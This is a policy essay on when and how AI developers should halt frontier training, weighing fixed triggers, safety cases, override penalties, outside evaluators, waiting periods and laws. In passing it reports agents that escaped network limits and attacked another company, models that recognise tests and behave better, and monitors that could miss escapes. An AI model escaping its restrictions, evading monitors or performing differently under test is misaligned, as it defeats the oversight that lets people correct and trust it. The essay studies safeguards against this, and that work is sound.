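AI changes faster than companies revise their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds for a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI met these criteria. Models that act alone for long periods, hide their abilities in tests or undermine safeguards did not yet meet them, so OpenAI listed these as subjects for research. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their network access and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had foreseen this general kind of failure, but not in enough detail to write a trigger for it.

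Contracts have the same problem, because they can't list everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that it therefore matters who has the right to decide in circumstances the contract doesn't mention. At an AI company, that right normally belongs to the executives, so when a new failure falls outside the halt policy, the decision is left to the people whose discretion the policy was supposed to limit.

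Karnofsky says he has very low confidence that he could specify robust conditions for a unilateral pause. Whether pausing is right would depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he doesn't know how to put either into a test. He argues that a commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they didn't. In that case, staff who find the rule unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

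### The grey zone

Karnofsky, one of the early designers of frontier safety frameworks, now thinks it was a mistake to expect models to cross a single recognisable line between safe and dangerous. The designers had hoped that the line would come early enough for companies to stop before they did serious harm, and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments and rivals. He calls the long period in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high the "grey zone". Anthropic spent more than nine months in this zone over the risk from biological weapons.

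A trigger for halting is hard to set when a developer's own safety limit is far below the risk at which its rivals would stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can show its models are safe enough only while the estimated chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent, and that its rivals would agree to stop only once the estimate reached 30 percent. If the estimate doubled every six months as the industry's models improved, it would take almost two and a half years to rise from 1 percent to 30 percent. A trigger at 1 percent would make the developer halt that long before its rivals were ready to join it, while a trigger at 30 percent would let everyone continue as the estimated risk rose thirtyfold.

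The grey zone may last even longer for risks that appear only in very advanced systems, because researchers can't study those in advance. But it is also a problem for case-by-case decisions, because when the evidence is unclear, people can defend whichever conclusion they prefer, and a manager who wants to continue can do so in good faith.

### Does a trigger make people less watchful?

The objection is that a rule will cause false alarms and miss emergencies. False alarms are a direct drawback of having the rule. But an emergency the rule misses might also have been missed without it, so the miss counts against the rule only if people relied on it when they would otherwise have noticed the danger and stopped. A rule can simply set a minimum, requiring a halt if any listed event happens and leaving people free to halt on other evidence if none does.

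Events in 2026 suggest that a developer with a list of thresholds can still use its judgment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused other work over failures that no capability threshold in its framework covered.

Still, a list does direct attention, as it did when Anthropic's staff concentrated on preventing model theft. Experimental evidence also indicates that people watch less carefully when they trust an automatic system. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automatic monitor during a simulated flight while they did other tasks. People whose monitor was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than people whose monitor varied in reliability. Staff at an AI company whose automatic triggers usually work could likewise miss the times they fail.

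How much complacency matters depends on how many failures the rule covers. Suppose that without a rule, staff would notice and stop half of all dangerous failures, and that a rule would cover 40 percent of failures and catch all of those. If staff stayed as alert as before, they would also catch half of the other 60 percent, for a total of 70 percent. The rule would do harm only if staff caught fewer than one in six of the failures it doesn't cover. But if the rule covered only 10 percent of failures, a drop from 50 to about 44 percent in the share of uncovered failures that staff catch would cancel the benefit. A company with a short list of triggers should therefore worry about complacency more than a company with a broad one.

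Legal liability might add to the problem. After an accident, a company would want to argue that it had crossed none of its published thresholds, and managers who expected this defence to work would have less reason to look for other dangers. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave staff two tasks that could help: seeking out "unknown-unknowns" and running safety drills. A drill would help most if it rehearsed a failure that the thresholds didn't cover.

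### How biased must people be before a rule is better?

False alarms matter little when a halt is brief. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitors inspect every token, or small unit of text, that a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff pause an activity under the company's 30-minute rule and the alert proves false, they can restart it as soon as they have checked. A rule that requires a halt of weeks or months needs a stronger justification.

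These numbers are only an illustration. An alarm has gone off, and continuing would do harm of between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Halting would mean a loss of 4. The decision-maker can tell how large the harm would be, so ideally she would halt whenever it was above 4. But she overstates the loss from halting by b, so she halts only when the harm is above 4 + b.

If b is 2, she wrongly continues when the harm is between 4 and 6. That happens after 20 percent of alarms and costs 1 on average each time, so she loses 0.2 per alarm compared with the ideal. For any b up to 6, her average loss is

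(b/10) × (b/2) = b²/20.

A rule that always halts is wrong whenever the harm is below 4, which happens after 40 percent of alarms. The average loss in those cases is 2, or 0.8 when averaged over all alarms.

| Who decides | Halts when harm is above | Average loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker with b = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Decision-maker with b = 2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Decision-maker with b = 4 | 8 | 0.8 |
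| Decision-maker with b = 5 | 9 | 1.25 |
| Always-halt rule | 0 | 0.8 |

The rule does better only if her bias, b, is above 4, which means she would have to treat a halt that costs 4 as though it cost more than 8. Her loss grows with the square of b because a larger bias makes her mistakes more frequent and worse, so a small bias does very little damage. Evidence that people lean towards continuing therefore justifies a rigid rule only if they lean strongly.

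In the earlier example of a nearly finished training run, the manager who counted $0.9 billion of past spending overstated the cost of halting by about 64 percent. The same error here would make b about 2.6, and discretion would still beat the rule. A decision-maker who bore only a quarter of the harm would do much worse, losing 1.8 per alarm. She would never halt, because even a harm of 10 would count as only 2.5 to her. So a conflict of interest can justify a rigid rule where the sunk-cost fallacy alone does not.

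The result also depends on how much people learn when the alarm sounds. Suppose the alarm were more informative, so that the harm was always between 3 and 7. The average would still be 5, but the rule would do better once b exceeded 1, because it would stop fewer harmless cases by mistake.

Suppose instead that the failure is so unfamiliar that the decision-maker knows only that the harm averages 5. An unbiased person would then halt every time, as the rule requires, while anyone with a b above 1 would always continue. Discretion is valuable because people at the scene may know more than the people who wrote the rule. If they don't understand the failure either, they lack that advantage, and the objection from unforeseen failures is much weaker.

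Economists have studied this trade-off in more general models. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos consider someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to overspend, and who will learn later how badly she needs money. They find that the best plan always sets a minimum level of saving and, under a condition on how likely different needs are, requires nothing else. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe study a central bank that knows more than the public about the economy but is tempted to create inflation. The best rule in their model is an upper limit on inflation, which should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. If the temptation is strong enough compared with the value of the bank's information, the bank should have no discretion.

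Both rules restrict people only in the direction they are tempted to go, so the saver may save more than the minimum and the bank may choose inflation below the limit. A minimum set of reasons to halt works the same way, because the developer may also halt for reasons not on the list. A developer could also accept limits on how it continues, such as a ban on internet access after certain alarms, and still choose to stop completely.

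However, these economists assume that whoever writes the rule knows every situation that might arise and how likely each one is. People writing a rule for AI don't know this. Nobody can say whether the harm from a new kind of failure ranges from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 10,000, and people disagree about how to deal with that ignorance.

### Does ignorance justify an earlier limit?

One answer is to set the limit so low that nobody needs to know where the danger begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. It comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need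 approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the agreement's limit would forbid anyone to train a similar model the same way. People could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues deliberately accept many false alarms to miss fewer emergencies.

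Higher stakes favour such a rule, at least if decision-makers ignore part of the harm. Suppose the harm in the example could be anything from 0 to 100, while halting still costs 4. The always-halt rule now loses only 0.08 per alarm, because it is wrong after 4 percent of them. A decision-maker who bears a quarter of the harm halts when it exceeds 16, and loses 0.72. But one who overstates the cost of halting by 2 loses only 0.02, since she will still stop when the harm is large. To justify a rigid rule, one must think both that the worst case is terrible and that the people in charge would fail to see it or wouldn't care enough.

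A cost of 4 is also too low for this proposal, because the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would go without useful AI and that the United States would give up its lead, but they think this is worth it to avoid even a 10 percent chance of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than that, or who expects AI to bring large medical advances soon, could accept their reasoning about uncertainty and still reject the agreement.

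A limit on computing power would require foresight too. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they cut the amount needed by two-thirds every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research and let the coalition change the limits. Officials would then have to judge which research is dangerous and recognise a new method before it made the old limit useless.

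### Stopping for lack of evidence

Under an ordinary trigger, work continues until someone finds a sign of danger. A rule can instead require the developer to stop unless it can show that continuing is safe enough, so nobody has to recognise the failure in advance.

A safety case would show this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

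OpenAI moved towards this approach after the escape of September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days later, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

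The guidelines call for evidence on whether training rewards bad behaviour, whether the model can get out of its restricted environment, and whether monitors would catch it misbehaving. They initially applied only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November OpenAI had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers.

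The most useful provision for unforeseen failures applies after a case has passed. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that if staff discover a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, they must immediately begin a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run. The rule therefore covers any problem that could undermine the case, whatever its cause.

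This might have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents set up their message board. Nobody predicted the board would end in an attack on another company. But a safety case for those runs would probably have claimed the agents were isolated, and the messages showed they weren't. Staff could have stopped the runs for that reason alone, if the team that noticed the messages had told whoever was responsible for the safety case.

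In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their developers intended. No one had to identify a particular fault in the large run, because it hadn't started, but OpenAI imposed the hold at its own discretion.

Karnofsky is sympathetic to basing law on safety cases. If governments had the will to keep risks low, he would want a system modelled on drug regulation, in which developers choose their own methods but must make a case that the risks are low. So he has doubts about fixed conditions for a unilateral pause, but not about every rule that could stop a company.

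But requiring a safety case doesn't remove the grey zone, where a developer can't show that the risk is either high or low. An ordinary trigger lets work continue there because it requires evidence of high risk, while a safety-case rule stops work until the developer can show that the risk is low. Better safeguards may shorten the wait, as they did when Anthropic protected its models against misuse for biological weapons in 2025. If no known safeguard is good enough, the rule could halt work for several years, which Karnofsky thinks a company shouldn't promise to do on its own.

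### Who judges the case?

OpenAI's guidelines make its own leaders the judges. According to 卜, a colleague first writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that leaders in charge of a run should answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident.

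Individual vetoes give the decision to whoever is least reluctant to halt. If three leaders in the first numerical example had biases of 1, 3 and 5, the leader with a bias of 1 would stop the run whenever the harm was above 5, and the average loss would be only 0.05. But three leaders who all had a bias of 5 would do no better than one. Leaders work for the same company and may own its shares, so their biases could easily be similar. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff, so that the veto holders don't all belong to one level of management.

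Honest people can write a worthless safety case when they already believe its conclusion. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it had missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the case as paperwork. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot pipe, a failure that engineers could have imagined in advance.

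AI companies may have less time for care than the engineers did. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and complained in October 2026 that it rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for caution. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says he blames the industry's culture and doubts that more regulation would be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a rule requiring a safety case could produce more documents without making anyone more careful.

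A safety case can also fail because it addresses every risk on a list but overlooks how two of them combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents have a 1 percent chance of escaping during a run, monitors miss 5 percent of escapes, and staff fail to stop 10 percent of those detected. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is about 1 in 690. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of escapes, the chance rises to about 1 in 180. thezvi worries about the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's treatment of the risks that remain after safeguards, and doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

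Test results may be misleading because an AI model, unlike an aircraft under inspection, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set levels above which the work can't go ahead. That would make test recognition another trigger for a halt, but it would work only if researchers could detect when a model recognised a test without revealing it.

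Developers could also avoid having to make a new case. In their memo of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by improving its reasoning and not need a new case, unless the other tests detected the improvement. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

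Independent reviewers could correct some of these faults, but they are hard to find. Karnofsky wants reviewers with no connections that might bias them or appear to. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to the nonprofits that would review the company. An unreasonable reviewer could also do real damage, since the company would struggle to rebut a public accusation without revealing secrets.

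OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, partly to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will put six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can therefore warn the public that a safety case is weak, but OpenAI's guidelines give the vetoes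 over a training run to the company's own leaders.

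## How can a halt be made binding and still leave room for judgment?

A company could let its leaders continue after an alarm but penalize them for doing so. It could also give the decision to someone else, or stop work briefly while people find out more. Governments can do more because they can also bind rival companies.

### Paying to override a halt

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a version of the first design for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the right to overrule her if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so people believe the banker's promise of low inflation. In a severe recession the government would accept the penalty. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough that the government has no reason to overrule her. Lohmann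 finds that the best penalty is above zero but low enough that the threat of overruling remains real.

Canada has had a similar arrangement since 1967. The finance minister can order the central bank to change its policy, but only in a written directive that the government must publish. No minister has ever issued one. This doesn't prove that the bank has always had its way, because the override also goes unused in Lohmann's model. Similarly, if an AI company's executives never overruled its safety staff, the staff might have been giving way whenever they expected to lose.

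The last section's model of biased judgment shows how large the cost should be. In it, continuing after an alarm does harm of between 0 and 10, halting costs 4, and the decision-maker overstates that cost by b. Now suppose the halt is automatic and she must pay c to override it. She overrides only if the harm is below 4 + b − c, so the charge offsets her bias, and the average loss becomes

(b − c)²/20.

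If b is 5, the results are:

| Charge for overriding, c | Halt stands when harm is above | Average loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0.8 |

A rule that always halts loses 0.8, so any charge between 1 and 9 loses less. Whoever sets the charge doesn't need to know b exactly. If b is equally likely to be 1 or 5, a charge of 3 loses 0.2 either way, while free discretion loses 0.65 on average.

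The formula assumes that the charge is a loss to the decision-maker but not to society, as with a fine the government can spend on something useful. If paying the charge destroyed something of value, the design would fail. With b and c both at 5, she would override after 40 percent of alarms and waste 5 each time, an average of 2 per alarm. In this example, no wasteful charge of any size does better than always halting.

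A fine also has to be large. In the earlier example of a nearly finished training run, halting meant giving up $1.4 billion, and a decision-maker who bore a quarter of the harm would halt only if the expected harm was above $5.6 billion. A fine of $1.05 billion for continuing would lower that threshold to the correct $1.4 billion. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose on a company that violates its own safety framework, would lower it by only $4 million. And if an executive wants to continue the run to protect her own reputation, a fine that the shareholders pay may not change her mind.

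Public disclosure could work without a court. A company would have to announce that an alarm had gone off, that it had continued anyway, and who had approved the decision. The announcement would embarrass the company most if the danger later proved real, so disclosure would punish the worst overrides most. But this works only if people care, and they might stop reading if a company announced an override every week. Publishing the details of a security flaw could also help attackers.

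Requiring board approval to override a halt slows executives down and forces them to explain themselves. But it does little to deter an override if the directors want the same thing as the executives.

A company can also avoid the charge by rewriting the rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment instead of using the escape clause. To prevent this, a policy could require a six-month wait before any change that loosens it takes effect. A bad rule would then last at least six months, but the company could still override it in the meantime by paying the charge.

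### Giving the decision to someone else

Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) explains why a government might want a central banker whose aims differ from its own. In the earlier inflation example, a bank that shared the public's aims produced inflation of 2 and a loss of 4. A banker who gave output half as much weight as the public does would produce inflation of 1 and cut the public's loss to 2.5. One who cared only about inflation would cut the loss to 2, but would do nothing to soften a recession. Rogoff therefore recommends a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about output.

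The same idea works for the AI service whose customers decide whether to keep a fallback. Continuing after an alarm did harm of 6, while halting did harm of 2 if customers had fallbacks and 10 if they didn't. Suppose the person in charge of halts counts the harm from continuing double. She would count it as 12, so she would halt even if customers had no fallbacks. Customers foresee this and keep their fallbacks, and the expected total improves from −2 to −1, just as it did under a binding rule. But she also takes mild alarms too seriously. If continuing would do harm of only 1.5, she would count it as 3 and halt, which would do harm of 2.

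If customers aren't reacting to what they expect, there is no reason to want someone overcautious, and the best person is unbiased. Either way, that person has to be hard to dismiss, because a chief executive who can replace the head of safety after an unwelcome halt still controls the decision.

A milder form of delegation takes the decision away from whoever started the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this with 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The employees imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million order. After the division had spent $60,000, a competitor looked likely to get the order. The employees could stop, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of earning back the $100,000. Continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000,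 compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping.

Half of them read that they had approved the spending, and half that a predecessor had. The scenario also either praised the judgment behind the spending or criticised it and said that people could view the result as a disaster. These were the numbers who continued:

| | Reassuring feedback | Critical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the spending themselves | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
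| Predecessor approved it | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

After reassurance, 39 percent of new managers continued, compared with 68 percent of the original ones. After criticism, new managers were more likely than the original ones to continue, although that difference could be due to chance. Across both kinds of feedback, 45 percent of new managers and 50 percent of the original ones continued, so replacing the manager made little difference overall.

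Barton and colleagues conclude that a company may do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about disappointing results. The evidence is limited because the participants only imagined approving the money, and the wording of the choice varied along with the feedback. Blunt criticism might also teach staff to hide bad news, which the experiment couldn't detect because everyone received accurate information.

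The people who launch an AI training run will probably be praised when the model turns out to be very capable, even if it has just crossed a danger threshold. That resembles the condition in which a new decision-maker helped. But a new decision-maker inside the same company still faces the same rivals, and a board depends on the executives for most of what it knows about a model.

### Outside evaluators

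People from outside the company have less to lose from a halt. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

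Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun this work. The company wants evaluators to own no shares in the firm they examine. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

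METR's terms for publishing are fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that each company still chooses its own reviewers. A company that dislikes a finding could choose someone else next time.

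Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and test results, leaving some things unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

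The access has, however, produced a finding that is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive says self-improving AI could become hard to control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

These evaluators can make it embarrassing to continue, but they can't order a halt. They could provide the public disclosure in Lohmann's design if they learn of an alarm in time. If they learn of it months later, the executives will already have made the decision, and those responsible may have left.

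### Waiting periods

Executives can also bind themselves to a short halt that starts without an alarm. Anthropic is testing one in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait, if they have found it safe for internal use. Amodei had written in September that pacing didn't mean halting training, and the wait stops only one internal use of a finished model.

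The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It gives human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build its successor. The wait doesn't depend on anyone finding evidence of danger, so the developer has less reason to distort its tests.

The length of the wait greatly affects how much it slows progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer produces a new frontier model every 90 days and that all progress on the next model depends on having the latest one. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 percent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would slow it by 40 to 50 percent. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

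AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer delay, under which AI research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, which is when the rule's supporters think the danger is greatest. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly could also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

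Any such rule needs someone to decide which work counts as research into more capable AI. A developer could describe such work as safety research, or use an unfinished version of a model before the wait began. It could also release several small improvements and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to spot this work with practice, and it would drop the exception for safety research if companies abused it.

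An alarm can also trigger a short automatic halt, which makes false alarms much less harmful. In the example where harm ranges from 0 to 10, a rule that always imposed a full halt lost 0.8 per alarm. Suppose instead that every alarm triggers a two-week halt, which loses 0.2, and that someone with a b of 1 then decides whether to continue. The average loss is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If a manager with a b of 5 decides, the average loss is 0.2 + 1.25 = 1.45, which is worse than having no automatic halt. A short halt is therefore worthwhile only if people learn something during it or a less biased person decides at the end.

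The default outcome if nobody decides also matters. Under Amodei's legal proposal, the wait would end after 60 to 90 days unless a government agency extended it. An agency with too few staff might let the wait expire without examining the model. If the halt instead lasted until the agency approved a restart, the same staff shortage would keep safe models idle, and companies would lobby to repeal the rule.

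### Who decides when work resumes?

The company that halts usually sets the conditions for restarting, often after the halt has begun. By then every extra day is expensive, and the staff who judge the repairs are often the people who made them. Anthropic, for instance, will decide for itself in January whether to end its training delay.

Conditions written before a halt are harder to bend, but a developer can satisfy even a clear one by trying repeatedly. Suppose a repair has failed, but the test has a 10 percent chance of passing it anyway. If the developer runs the test up to ten separate times and restarts after the first pass, it has a 65 percent chance of restarting with the fault still there. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers look at the data repeatedly. A restart condition should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the developer to publish the failures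 along with the pass.

OpenAI wants developers to agree on such conditions before they need them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman explain in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the capability limits the company's leaders proposed on 30 November 2026 are meant to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor how a model behaves, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In an essay eight days before the proposal, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on which improvements in monitoring they need before crossing each threshold.

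If every leading developer accepted the limits, none would fall behind by waiting. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. But the limits would change as safeguards improved and people became more capable, so whoever revised them would have much of the discretion the limits were supposed to remove. A company near a limit would have a strong reason to argue that monitoring had improved enough to relax it. A revision would be more credible if companies nowhere near the limit, or a government, had to agree to it.

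### What the law requires

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. A law could define when a company must halt and have an outsider judge whether that condition has been met, but the main American state laws on frontier AI don't order anyone to halt.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

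California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise to halt can become enforceable there. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents lets a company make bolder promises in one than in the other.

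The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. But withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop its developer from training or using it in California. A voluntary code of practice covers development too. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria.

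The Act also requires organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, to suspend use of a system and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it is dangerous. This duty has not yet taken effect, and it doesn't apply to training runs.

In June, Amodei proposed that American law let the government block or reverse the release of a model that outside testers found too dangerous, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. By November, Mynavi News reports, he wanted this power to cover training and internal use as well. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. This would give managers a reason to look for dangers that the rules didn't mention.

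A legal halt binds rivals within the same country and takes the decision away from people who would lose money from halting. It also gives officials power they could misuse. Amodei would limit that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and add protections against political favouritism. AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but harder to abuse, because it applies to every frontier developer equally.

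One of its proposals would pause progress by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The hardware would keep earning money, which would make the halt cheaper, and auditors would only have to check whether outside customers were using it. But companies could prepare training data before the pause began, and people could keep finding more efficient ways to run the models.

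AI Futures Project would prefer to have several outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, if they could do this well. Its example is a limit of roughly 1 percent a month on the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. AI Futures Project admits that the limit is enormously high, but chose it to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and it would be hard to build an institution that could resist them.

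### Halts that are expensive to reverse

Even a strict law lasts only as long as the government is willing to enforce it. The "hardwired pause" would end the production of chips that can train frontier models, so that a change of mind would be slow and expensive. Three Berkeley professors from the group that proposed it argue in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more.

Controls on AI chips rely on how few companies can make the equipment needed to produce them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, each of which fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Governments would phase out older chips as chips that run only approved models became plentiful. To train a model well beyond today's best, anyone breaking the halt would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would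 have to disguise what the chips were doing. Researchers could still use some training chips in internationally governed centres if they declared their work.

The pause would ease competition if the United States and China both joined, and it would make it hard for either to give in to temptation later. The professors admit that it might fail if governments couldn't count the training chips that already exist, or if more efficient methods made secret training easier. The owners of the approved models could also become monopolists.

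The money spent on reversing the pause would also be wasted, whereas a government can spend the proceeds of a fine. In the override example, a wasteful charge could at best match a rule that always halts, and only if it was so high that nobody paid it. The hardwired pause therefore suits people who already think that a long halt is right and that new evidence is unlikely to change their minds. Some of the new chips might have an approved model built permanently into them. If researchers later found a dangerous flaw in that model, they couldn't fix it by retraining, and withdrawing the model would mean replacing the hardware.

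Other critics want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar replied to Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." A ban would leave companies no escape clause and no restart date. But officials would still have to judge whether a system would be too powerful for people to control before anyone finished building it.
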